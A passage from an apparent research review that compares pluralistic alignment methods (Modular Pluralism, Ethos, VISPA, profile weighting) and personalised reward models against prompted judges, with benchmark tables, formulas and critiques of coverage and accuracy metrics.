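| Jensen-Shannon distance from a country's answers (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

Modular Pluralism also covered more values in its responses. The test used Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of situations such as "taking down 4chan", each with a list of the values, rights and duties that bear on it. For each listed value, a small model checks whether any sentence of the response implies the value's explanation. Coverage is the share of listed values that pass. In the two models the paper focuses on, Modular Pluralism's coverage was 28% and 50% higher than the best alternative's.

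Modular Pluralism needs a capable main model. Adding community models to Llama-2-7B lowered coverage by 10.6%, but adding them to the 13B and 70B versions raised it by 72% and 88%. The prompt also did better than Modular Pluralism in some of the less prominent tests. With the base version of Gemma-7B, for instance, the prompt covered 28.7% of the values, against 26.7% for Modular Pluralism.

### A health benchmark with the opposite result

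*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on health questions, where religion, culture and personal values often conflict. Its benchmark consists of items filtered from existing datasets, including Value Kaleidoscope, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. It has 1,649 situations for testing coverage, 15,340 items for steering and 1,857 for proportions. People who checked a tenth of the data judged about 80% of that sample to be about health.

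The table shows the percentage of values that each method covered with the chat versions of eight models:

| Main model | No instruction | Prompt | Routing | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 28.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 20.2 | 14.8 |
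| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.8 | 18.1 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt worked better than both mixtures of specialised models in every comparison. Modular Pluralism came last with seven of the eight models, performing worse than no instruction.

The results were more mixed for the base versions, where the prompt won with five of the eight models. Routing won with Llama-2-7B (25.3% against 22.7% for the prompt) and with the base model that stands in for ChatGPT (19.1% against 17.4%). Modular Pluralism won with Llama-3-8B (20.0% against 16.0%). Shetty and colleagues write that single models beat Modular Pluralism with all eight models in both versions, but the Llama-3-8B result in their own table contradicts this.

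Steering results also favoured single models. On survey questions, the best single-model result beat both mixtures for all eight chat models, though in one case by less than half a percentage point. On judging a situation from the standpoint of a given value, the prompted ChatGPT scored 69.8% and Modular Pluralism 47.0%. The mixtures scored higher on this task only with the three Llama 2 models, where no method got above 36%.

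### Why the two papers disagree

Response length is part of the explanation. The coverage measure checks one sentence at a time, so a longer response has more chances to match each value, and the benchmark partly measures how much each system writes. With ChatGPT, prompted responses averaged 11.6 sentences and Modular Pluralism's averaged 5.2. Dividing coverage by the number of sentences gives 2.8 percentage points per sentence for the prompt and 3.5 for Modular Pluralism. Modular Pluralism also has higher coverage per sentence with five of the other seven chat models. This calculation favours short responses too much, because the later sentences of a long response often repeat values it has already covered.

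Human judgements partly avoid this problem, but they also conflict. In the original paper, people comparing pairs of responses clearly preferred Modular Pluralism's to the prompted ones. In the health study, the prompt did best of the three alternatives against Modular Pluralism with both human judges and GPT-4, though the humans judged Modular Pluralism less harshly than GPT-4 did.

The subject matter could also explain some of the reversal, because the community models were trained on political news, not medical ethics. But how each team ran the system also seems to matter. A later paper by some of the health study's researchers reran Modular Pluralism on essentially the original situations, with Llama-2-13B as the main model. The system covered 22.2% of the values, about a quarter less than the 29.4% in the original paper. Since coverage fell even on these situations, the subject matter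 can't explain all of the system's poor results on health questions.

### Matching proportions

Modular Pluralism did much better in the health study when the task was to match how people in different countries answered poll questions. It had the lowest distance with six of the eight chat models. This table averages the published Jensen-Shannon distances over all eight models:

| Method | Chat versions | Base versions |
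|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.374 | 0.264 |
| Prompt | 0.367 | 0.268 |
| Routing | 0.456 | 0.313 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.324 | 0.266 |

The base models did as well without the community models as with them, and better than any method did with the chat versions. The advantage therefore appears only where chatbot training has made the main model overconfident. When the six comments push such a model toward different options, averaging the results spreads its probability out again. The entropy of ChatGPT's answers, a measure of this spread, was 0.32 with no instruction and 1.06 with Modular Pluralism. Its base model's entropy was 0.98 on its own. Routing can't do this because it uses only one comment.

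Averaging is a sensible fix, but asking the main model to state percentages, as Meister and colleagues did, would take less compute. Neither study tested that approach.

The specialists' knowledge does seem to help. In the original experiments, the gain was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect from community models trained on American news and mostly Western discussions. Adding one model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% on average, and adding one for Asian culture reduced it by 5.2% for Japan and India.

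The health study's test of proportions also includes moral dilemmas, on which the prompt did better with four of the eight chat models and Modular Pluralism did better with the other four. The dilemmas use fixed targets rather than poll results. The target is 100% for one action when the choice is clear and 50% for each when it isn't, so a system can score well on the unclear ones just by favouring neither action.

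### Replacing the specialists

If the community models are the weak part, replacing them should help. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with prompted roles and keeps the rest of the system. In its method, Ethos, a reasoning model generates six personas for each situation, such as a public health official who wants to reduce harm to the population. Each persona has a core value, an ethical theory, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. An ordinary chatbot model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a comment of about 180 words as each persona, and the main model summarises, selects or averages as before.

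Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, produce the comments by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They start with 31 values, from tradition to karma, and use a small classifier to pick the six most relevant to the situation. For each one, Llama-3-8B writes a comment while the system adds a vector to its activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction for the value

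To find the direction, the researchers collected pairs of texts that describe the same scenario, one expressing the value and the other opposing it. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the language model's activations to tell the two apart. The system steers along the direction that best separates them, using the smallest strength at which the probe assigns a high probability to the value being present. The researchers call the method "training-free" because the language model's weights don't change, though the probes do need training.

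Both new methods covered more values than Modular Pluralism with all seven chat models tested. However, the two papers take their baselines from the health study and omit the prompting baseline, which was usually the strongest. The next table includes it and shows all figures as percentages of values covered.

| Main model | Prompt | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.9 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
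| Gemma-7B | 40.6 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.4 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 33.0 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.4 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 32.2 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

Ethos beat the prompt with three models and lost with four. One of its wins is tiny, and another is doubtful because a second table in the paper gives only 25.5% for what looks like the same set-up with Qwen2.5-14B. VISPA beat the prompt with all seven models, but by only 2 to 3 points with five of them. That is a small gain for six extra comments, which take about 46 seconds per question to generate on the researchers' hardware.

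Differences in the instructions may explain some of these gains. Ethos prompts each persona to include two or three "core moral values" and "specific rights or duties", the same things the benchmark counts. The single model is prompted only for diverse values and perspectives. It might well score as high if it were told to name the relevant values, rights and duties.

On a sample of the original Modular Pluralism tests, with Llama-2-13B as the main model, the two newer methods were close to each other except in matching proportions:

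| Test | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values covered | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Steering accuracy | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Zheng and colleagues also had two people compare responses to 100 health situations. The two raters preferred VISPA to Modular Pluralism in 65% of cases and to the model with no instruction in 84%. This suggests that they found Modular Pluralism's responses more pluralistic than those of the model with no instruction, although the coverage measure usually ranks that model higher. This comparison didn't include the prompted model either.

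### Poor mixing or poor specialists?

Summarising seems to be a serious bottleneck for covering values. Shetty and colleagues found that the community models' six comments together covered 47.8% of the values in the health benchmark before the main model summarised them, whereas the chat models' final responses covered 15% to 25%. Some loss is inevitable because six comments contain far more sentences than one response. But the main model also gave too much weight to comments in certain positions, so a better summariser might keep more of the content.

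The specialised training added little to the comments. Shetty and colleagues replaced the community models with Mistral-7B given only a role in the prompt, such as an environmental health activist. Six of these roles covered 44.2% of the values, slightly less than the six trained models did, and ten covered 49.4%. Adding a role takes a few lines of text, while adding a community model requires a collection of that community's writing and a training run.

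The choice of perspectives may matter less than having several of them. When Zheng and colleagues replaced VISPA's six most relevant values with six random ones, average coverage over six main models fell by only about 2 points. In a test of Ethos with Qwen2.5-7B, coverage was 38.0% with one persona, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six, so almost all of the gain came from going from one persona to three.

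Narrow training text was a problem in some tests. In the original paper, adding community models for several continents to the six political ones raised ChatGPT's coverage from 29.0% to 37.8%, but worsened predictions of American groups' answers. In the health study, replacing the political models with cultural ones raised coverage by at most 2.5 points. Using a main model specialised in mental health didn't help Modular Pluralism.

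The specialists were also small, and Ethos tests most directly whether their size matters. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, write the comments instead of Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy at answering survey questions from a group's perspective rose clearly with six of the seven main models. With ChatGPT as the main model, it rose from 49.9% to 74.0%, well above the 58.6% that prompted ChatGPT scored in the health study. But coverage of values rose with three main models and fell with four, and the match with the target proportions for moral dilemmas got worse with five.

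Stronger specialists therefore seem to help most with steering, where the main model needs only one good comment. But ChatGPT may have just passed on a stronger model's answer, and no result in the paper rules this out, so the better comparison is with DeepSeek-V3 answering alone. VISPA is a year newer, but Llama-3-8B still writes its comments, so it doesn't show how much strong specialists can help with coverage.

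### Specialists trained on the task

Community models are trained on articles and posts, then tested on kinds of questions that were not part of their training. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained single models on the task itself. They used Value Kaleidoscope, where the model decides whether a value supports an action, opposes it or does neither, and OpinionQA, where it predicts a group's most common answer. They compared models prompted to reason step by step with models trained in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to give the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning, it writes its reasoning and an answer several times, receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that earned the reward.

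| Model | Value Kaleidoscope, accuracy | Value Kaleidoscope, balanced | OpinionQA, accuracy | OpinionQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 62.4% | 55.2% | 53.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 65.5% | 60.0% | 55.7% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 76.5% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.1% | 66.2% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 78.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% | 60.5% |
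| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the two small models by 13 to 15 percentage points, but a prompted GPT-4.1 came within about 3 points of the fine-tuned models on both datasets. Switching from the prompted Llama 3 8B to GPT-4.1 achieved 96% of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning on Value Kaleidoscope and 90% on OpinionQA. These percentages are not quite comparable with the usual share of the trained gain recovered, because the model changes as well as the method, but they are useful for deciding whether to train a small model or pay for a better one.

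The results differ on balanced accuracy, which measures accuracy separately for each correct answer and averages the results, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. If 90 of 100 correct answers are "supports" and 10 are "opposes", a model that always chooses "supports" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. By this measure, GPT-4.1 beat every trained model on Value Kaleidoscope. On OpinionQA, it was 11 to 19 points behind the fine-tuned models and about 25 points behind those trained by reinforcement learning. The gap on OpinionQA was 11 to 18 points by macro F1, which also penalises choosing a rare answer too often.

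GPT-4.1 was usually right when a group's answer was a common one and often wrong otherwise. The trained models had learned from the same dataset how often each answer is correct, which a prompt alone doesn't provide. The gap is hard to interpret beyond that, because survey questions have different options and this calculation may identify answers only by their position in the list.

Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy on both datasets. With Llama 3 8B, it needed only 10% to 20% of the Value Kaleidoscope examples, and 25% to 30% of the OpinionQA examples, to match the other kinds of training. Modular Pluralism with the same model had an accuracy of 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope in the original paper, barely above the 62.4% from prompting the model to reason. Its balanced accuracy was clearly better, at 63.6% against 55.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that, unlike their own method,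 Modular Pluralism works on new datasets without labelled examples.

### Fitting the mixture to real answers

A mixture can also learn from real answers without training any of its members. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, give one language model many different profiles, built from traits such as political ideology or attitude to risk, and have each profile answer a survey. They don't try to make the profiles resemble real respondents. Instead, they choose weights for the profiles so that the weighted answers match the real percentages on some of the questions, by minimising

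Σ (real share − weighted share of profiles choosing the option)² + α Σ |w(j)|

The first sum covers every option of every question used for fitting. The second penalises the weights, w(j), which pushes most of them to zero and leaves a small set of useful profiles. A larger α leaves fewer profiles. The system then uses the same weights to predict answers to the remaining questions.

On 14 Pew surveys, the method's average squared error on unseen questions was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points per option. Wang and colleagues report a 41% improvement over prompting baselines, at a cost of about 80 cents per survey. The method was also competitive with a fine-tuned model while using less than 3% as much survey data.

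Modular Pluralism gave six American political communities equal weight for every question and country. Here each profile's weight depends on the real answers, so a profile that resembles nobody in particular can still be useful if it corrects the others' errors. But the method needs real percentages for part of the same survey, and it predicts only a population's totals, so it can't write a balanced response or answer from one person's perspective.

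## Do personalised reward models predict people's choices better than a prompted judge?

Personalised reward models have not clearly beaten a well-prompted judge at predicting real people's choices. In the most direct comparison, the two had close results, and an ordinary reward model that used no information about individual users did better than either. Personalised models have beaten prompted ones by large margins on simulated users who wanted opposite things, but the prompted models in those tests were small.

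### How one shared score hides disagreement

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into choices. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to request x, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

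The formula does not depend on who is choosing. Suppose 60% of users like brevity and pick the brief response 90% of the time, while the other 40% like detail and pick the brief response 10% of the time. Overall, people pick the brief response 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, so the best shared score gives it a small lead of ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. That lead describes neither group, because the brief response should be ahead by 2.2 for users who like brevity and behind by 2.2 for users who like detail.

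| | Users who like brevity | Users who like detail | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share picking the brief response | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Shared model's predicted share | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the shared model | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Accuracy of a perfect personalised model | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that more data or a larger model cannot fix this. Suppose there are K groups, each with at least a share ρ of users, and V is the variance across groups in the probability of picking a given response. A shared score then adds at least 2ρKV to the average loss, where the loss is −log of the probability given to the actual choice. In the example, V is 0.16, so the minimum is 2 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.26, and the actual extra loss is 0.36. If both groups had the same taste, V would be zero and a shared score would add no loss. How much personalisation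 can help therefore depends on how much people disagree.

### Three ways to personalise the score

Variational preference learning (VPL) represents each user by a list of numbers. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an encoder network produces these numbers from some of the user's past choices, and a decoder network uses them to score new responses. The two networks are trained together, so the numbers come to represent whatever best predicts a user's choices. A new user only has to supply some choices, and the model doesn't need retraining. The numbers are similar to the written value descriptions that Sorensen and colleagues tested, except that people can't interpret the numbers.

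The pluralistic alignment framework (PAL) treats each person's taste as a blend of a few typical ones, or prototypes. Training learns a score for each prototype, r(k), and a weight for each user on each prototype, w(u, k). In simplified form, the score for user u is

r(u, x, A) = Σ w(u, k) r(k, x, A)

Suppose one prototype rewards brevity and scores the brief response 2.2 points above the other response, while a second prototype rewards detail and scores it 2.2 points below. For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the brief response leads by 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.88, which gives a 71% chance that the user picks it. A few choices can be enough to fit a user, because the system estimates only two weights rather than a whole scoring function. But the blend can't represent a preference that is missing from both prototypes.

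MiCRo also learns several scoring functions, but their weights depend on the request, since the same person may want a brief answer about train times and a detailed one about a diagnosis. It averages the functions' probabilities instead of their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ f(k, x) σ(r(k, x, A) − r(k, x, B))

Here f(k, x) is the weight of function k for request x, set by a small network called a router. Training has two stages. The system first learns the functions and the router from pooled choices, without any record of who made each one, and a penalty stops one function from taking all the weight. The router then learns from a much smaller set of choices that come with context, such as an instruction from the user or some demographic details. For each of these choices, the system calculates better weights using a rule called Hedge:

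new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−loss / τ)

The loss is again the −log probability, and a smaller τ makes the weights change faster. Suppose two functions start with equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the user choosing the detailed response. If the user does choose it and τ = 1, the new weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The router learns to predict such weights from the context, so it can also handle new contexts.

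Shen and colleagues report that MiCRo matches methods that need much more detailed labels. But in two of its three training datasets, the conflicting preferences come from ratings of different qualities of a response rather than from different people.

### Building a judge's prompt from past choices

SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, leaves the judge's weights alone and searches for a good prompt instead:

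1. A language model reads pairs of responses that the user has already judged. For each pair, it explains which response the user might prefer and makes a prediction. It knows nothing about the user yet, so the explanation is only a guess. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction.
2. The system does this ten times with different subsets of the user's choices. It keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user.
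3. The model writes a persona based on those explanations.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the system runs a similar search for the past choices that work best as examples.

The judge then receives the persona and the examples along with each new pair. The search relies on very little evidence, because the typical Chatbot Arena user in the experiments had made only seven choices in total.

The personas describe their individual users only loosely. Participants in PRISM had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its user's description. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the personas, 56% matched, compared with 46% to 47% when personas were paired with random users.

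### An ordinary reward model did better than both

To compare the methods, Ryan and colleagues selected 131 users from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM, each with at least five recorded pairs. They removed requests with little scope for personalisation and kept only pairs on which five prompted judges strongly disagreed. This last filter makes the test hard for every method, but probably hardest for prompted judges, because it removes the pairs that are easy for them.

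The table gives pairwise accuracy for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The "ordinary reward model" is a Bradley-Terry model fine-tuned on choices from the same dataset, with no information about who made them.

| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
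| Judge with best SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| VPL | 54.9% | – | 58.2% | – |
| PAL | 56.7% | – | 54.2% | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary reward model plus personas | 67.3% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

With the 70B model, SynthesizeMe beat the best other prompt by 4.4 percentage points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The examples produced all of this gain. With personas alone, the 70B judge scored below 54% on both datasets, worse than with no information about the user. Personas alone did raise the 8B model's accuracy, from 53.7% to 57.4% on Arena and from 52.8% to 53.7% on PRISM. They helped more when the instruction for writing them had been tuned with the 70B model. The prompted 70B judge also beat Group Preference Optimization, the only existing personalised method tested at that size, which scored 58.1% on Arena and 55.7% on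 PRISM.

The ordinary reward model beat all of these methods by a wide margin. The best prompt's gain over the 70B judge with no user information was 36% of the ordinary model's gain on Arena and 37% on PRISM.

Part of a personalised reward model's lead over a prompted judge may come from learning what people on the platform generally like, rather than from modelling differences between them. On PRISM, training the 8B model without personas raised accuracy by 11.5 points over the uninformed judge. The model probably learned general preferences, such as for a certain length or tone, and where people's taste differs from a chatbot's. Adding personas then changed accuracy by at most about a point in the table, well within the margins of error. To measure how much of the lead comes from personalisation, a study has to compare the personalised model with an ordinary reward model trained on the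 same data.

In this comparison, the ordinary model trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 entries from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The personalised methods need several choices from each user, so they apparently trained on far less. VPL and PAL might have done much better with more data.

Newer judges closed the gap only on the Arena dataset. With a plain prompt and no user information, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 68.1% on Arena, about the same as the 8B ordinary reward model, and the SynthesizeMe prompt lowered this to 66.4%. On PRISM it scored only 56.5%, or 57.8% with SynthesizeMe. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the model on the public Arena data. The PRISM result fits this explanation, since greater general ability would presumably have helped there too. If they are right, Gemini's Arena score is a second example of the effect of training on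 a platform's choices.

### Simulated users with opposite tastes

Dong and colleagues did include an ordinary reward model trained on the same choices. They compared eight methods on three datasets. One has six invented users with preferences such as expert or simple language. Another, from *PersonalLLM* (2024), uses eight existing reward models as the "users", and each user's choice is the response that its model scores higher. The third has five real annotators who chose between summaries of Reddit posts.

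For the prompting baseline, a program found the user's three most similar past choices and put them in a language model's prompt. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets, of 35,000 to 100,000 choices.

| Method | Invented users | Reward models as users | Real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three retrieved choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| One ordinary reward model for everyone | 49% | 74% | 64% |
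| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared reward model with learned user numbers | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The best method learns a list of numbers for each known user. Its training balances predicting choices with and without the user's identity, so users can benefit from each other's data.

Prompting did no better than random guessing here, which Dong and colleagues blame on the model's limited ability. The model had only 7 billion parameters and seems to have been Llama-2-7B, from 2023. The result shows that a small, old model can't work out a person's taste from three examples, but it is weak evidence about the judges people would use now.

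The large gains from personalisation also come from the simulated users. Personalisation raised accuracy from 49% to 86% for them, but that dataset was built so that at least one user disagreed with the others on every pair. For the real annotators, it raised accuracy by four points. VPL gained nothing over the ordinary model, and separate reward models for each annotator did slightly worse. The five annotators mostly agreed, and their majority choice matched each annotator's own choice 81% to 87% of the time. Personalisation could help more in a group that disagrees more, although real people also contradict themselves, which the simulated users never do.

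Average accuracy can hide how well a model predicts the choices of people with unusual tastes. One simulated user, itself a reward model, agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The ordinary model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, the best personalised model with 57% and a separate model with 71%. The prompted model reached 60%, higher than the best personalised model, although it was near chance overall. One simulated user can't establish a pattern, but a judge that never learned the majority's taste at least doesn't use it to predict everyone else's choices.

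Training on these choices also made reward models worse at other tasks. Dong and colleagues call this the "personalization tax", but the damage seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data rather than from personalisation. On a standard safety test, the original reward model scored 92%. After training on the invented users' choices, the separate models scored 82% and the ordinary model scored 70%. Forcing one model to fit contradictory choices made the damage worse. Prompting avoids this problem, as it does the side effects of survey training.

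### Can a model learn from choices in its prompt?

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests this with synthetic preferences. Either response in a pair could be right, depending on the user, so a model can't succeed by knowing what most people like and has to use the past choices in its prompt. Untuned models struggled, and fine-tuned models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters did better. The paper concludes that fine-tuning is "almost necessary".

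The experiments in *PersonalLLM* suggest one reason for the difficulty. An 8B chat model wrote responses for simulated users after reading examples of responses they had preferred or rejected. It did best when the prompt contained only preferred responses, so it made little use of the contrast between the two kinds. Even mislabelled examples were better than none, probably because stronger models had written all the examples, which made them worth imitating whatever their label.

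Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models use the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a user's past choices. They gave each model four of these choices, then swapped the labels on some of them so that the correct prediction for a new pair reversed. On average, the models reversed their predictions only 14% of the time. Explicitly instructing one model to use the labels did not reliably help.

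Unlike ordinary prompted judges, these models were reward models with half a billion to one billion parameters that Wang and colleagues had already trained to read past choices in the prompt. On one dataset, the examples raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to between 97% and 99.8%, but accuracy on new pairs was only 52% to 53%. The models had evidently learned shortcuts, such as associating certain earlier questions with certain answers. The experiment shows that training a small model on prompts with examples isn't enough to make it infer preferences from them, though a large untuned model might still be able to.

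Their alternative, test-time training, changes a few of the model's weights each time it meets a user's choices. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for the chosen and rejected responses in a past pair, and k the list for a new response. In simplified form, the update changes the new response's score by

c Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

where the sum covers the past pairs and c is a positive constant. A new response gains points for resembling what the user chose and loses points for resembling what the user rejected. If k⁺ is (1, 0), k⁻ is (0, 1) and k is (0.8, 0.3), the score rises by 0.5c. Swapping the labels lowers it by 0.5c instead, so the model can't ignore them.

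With this method, predictions reversed 78% of the time after the swap. On a dataset of simulated users who value either helpfulness or honesty, the smaller model's accuracy was 49.9% with no user information, 53.3% with examples in the prompt and 75.4% with test-time training. VPL scored 50.2%. The update needs no separate fine-tuning run for each user, and scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with examples in the prompt. But the model first needs ordinary training to use such updates, and the method hasn't been tried here on real users.

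The results for SynthesizeMe point to model size as a large part of the explanation. This table shows how much accuracy changed when Ryan and colleagues gave an untuned judge selected examples of a user's choices, without a persona:

| Size of the judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −1.1 points | No change |
| 8 billion parameters | +1.4 points | +2.1 points |
| 70 billion parameters | +5.3 points | +3.4 points |

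The Arena figures have margins of error of about four points, so any single figure is weak evidence on its own. Still, the gain grew with model size on both datasets. The 70B judge also improved by about 0.8 points for each additional Arena choice it was given, up to the 15 tested. A large enough untuned model can therefore learn something about real people from a handful of their choices.

Small models seem to need training to predict people's choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on many users so that it learns to infer a new user's preferences from a few labelled choices. The model still gets its information about that user from the prompt, much like the Spectrum-tuned models that predicted survey answers.

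### Does a larger model help?

Training can make up for a model's smaller size on a narrow task. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge which of two texts better matches a person's writing style, given a sample of that person's writing. They built about 17,200 training pairs from news articles, emails and essays. The matching text was usually another piece by the same author or a copy with some words replaced by synonyms. The other text came from a different author or from a language model, which sometimes imitated the original author's style. The researchers first trained the models on explanations written by a 72B model, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for scoring the matching text higher.

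Li and colleagues report that their models beat others of similar size and matched much larger ones, including on authors and kinds of text that were not in the training data. But the correct answer here depends on who wrote a text, not on what anyone prefers, and people don't necessarily want a chatbot to write as they do. The standard test also covers only five authors.

Larger models were not reliably more accurate on *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 2,830 questions that people had asked online about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question has a rubric, a list of points that the person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them, and the judge or reward model had to pick the one that fitted the rubric. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three subjects.

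| System | Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompted | None | 72–76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | None | 67–74% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | None | 65–71% |
| Ordinary reward model, 8B | None | 58–61% |
| PAL, 8B | Profile of past questions | 52–57% |
| VPL, 8B | Profile of past questions | 63–71% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompted | Profile and the correct rubric | 98–99% |

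The prompted judges mostly beat the trained models, even when the judges had no information about the user. The 8B models had trained on Chatbot Arena choices, so they could not have learned the general preferences these rubrics reflect. This fits the idea that a reward model's advantage on its own platform comes largely from training on data from that platform. Larger trained models weren't reliably better. The ordinary reward model scored 69% to 71% when built on a 3B model, about ten points more than the 8B version. One commercial-scale family of general reward models also got worse in every subject when it grew from 7 to 20 billion parameters.

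With no information about the user, accuracy was 72% to 76%, whereas it would be 50% if the two answers differed only in personal fit. Ma and colleagues argue that this is because many people's rubrics overlap with what anyone would want. Their human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the paper says the answers differ only in how well they fit the user. A judge could therefore do fairly well just by choosing the generally better answer. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers.

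The last row shows that the difficulty is working out what the user wants. The judge was almost perfect when it was given the rubric, but general reward models became less accurate when they were given the user's raw history of questions. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the history, which removed this loss and often improved accuracy. Models had the same weakness when they had to pick out a few relevant statements from a long list of values. These results suggest using a trained model to work out what the person cares about and a prompted judge to apply it. However, picking the right answer from a pair is only a partial test. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that reward accuracy only weakly predicted the behaviour of the models being guided.

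### Small trained models and strong judges on human ratings

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared personalised reward models and prompted judges with people's opinions of personalised responses. The users came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Five language models each wrote a generic response and a personalised one that used facts about the user, such as an interest in music. Three annotators then rated which response was better on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. They judged 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones.

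The next table shows how closely each judge's ratings followed the annotators' average, using Spearman's correlation.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B, prompted | 3.41 | 0.11 |
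| Small trained reward models | – | About 0.3 |

The trained reward models roughly matched GPT-5.4, although the largest had only about 1.5 billion parameters. They also had little training data, because annotators had rated only 367 combinations of a response pair and a fact about the user. Matching GPT-5.4 this way is a good result for training if cost matters. But the trained models didn't beat the strongest prompted judges, and both the models and the judges were far from reliable.

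The task is difficult partly because the annotators disagreed with each other, with a correlation of only 0.325. A predictor can correlate more strongly than that with the average of three annotators' ratings, because an average is steadier than one person's rating. By a standard formula, the reliability of the average is 3 × 0.325 / (1 + 2 × 0.325) = 0.59, so a perfect predictor of the annotators' shared opinion would have a correlation of about √0.59 = 0.77. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 therefore leaves a lot of room for improvement.

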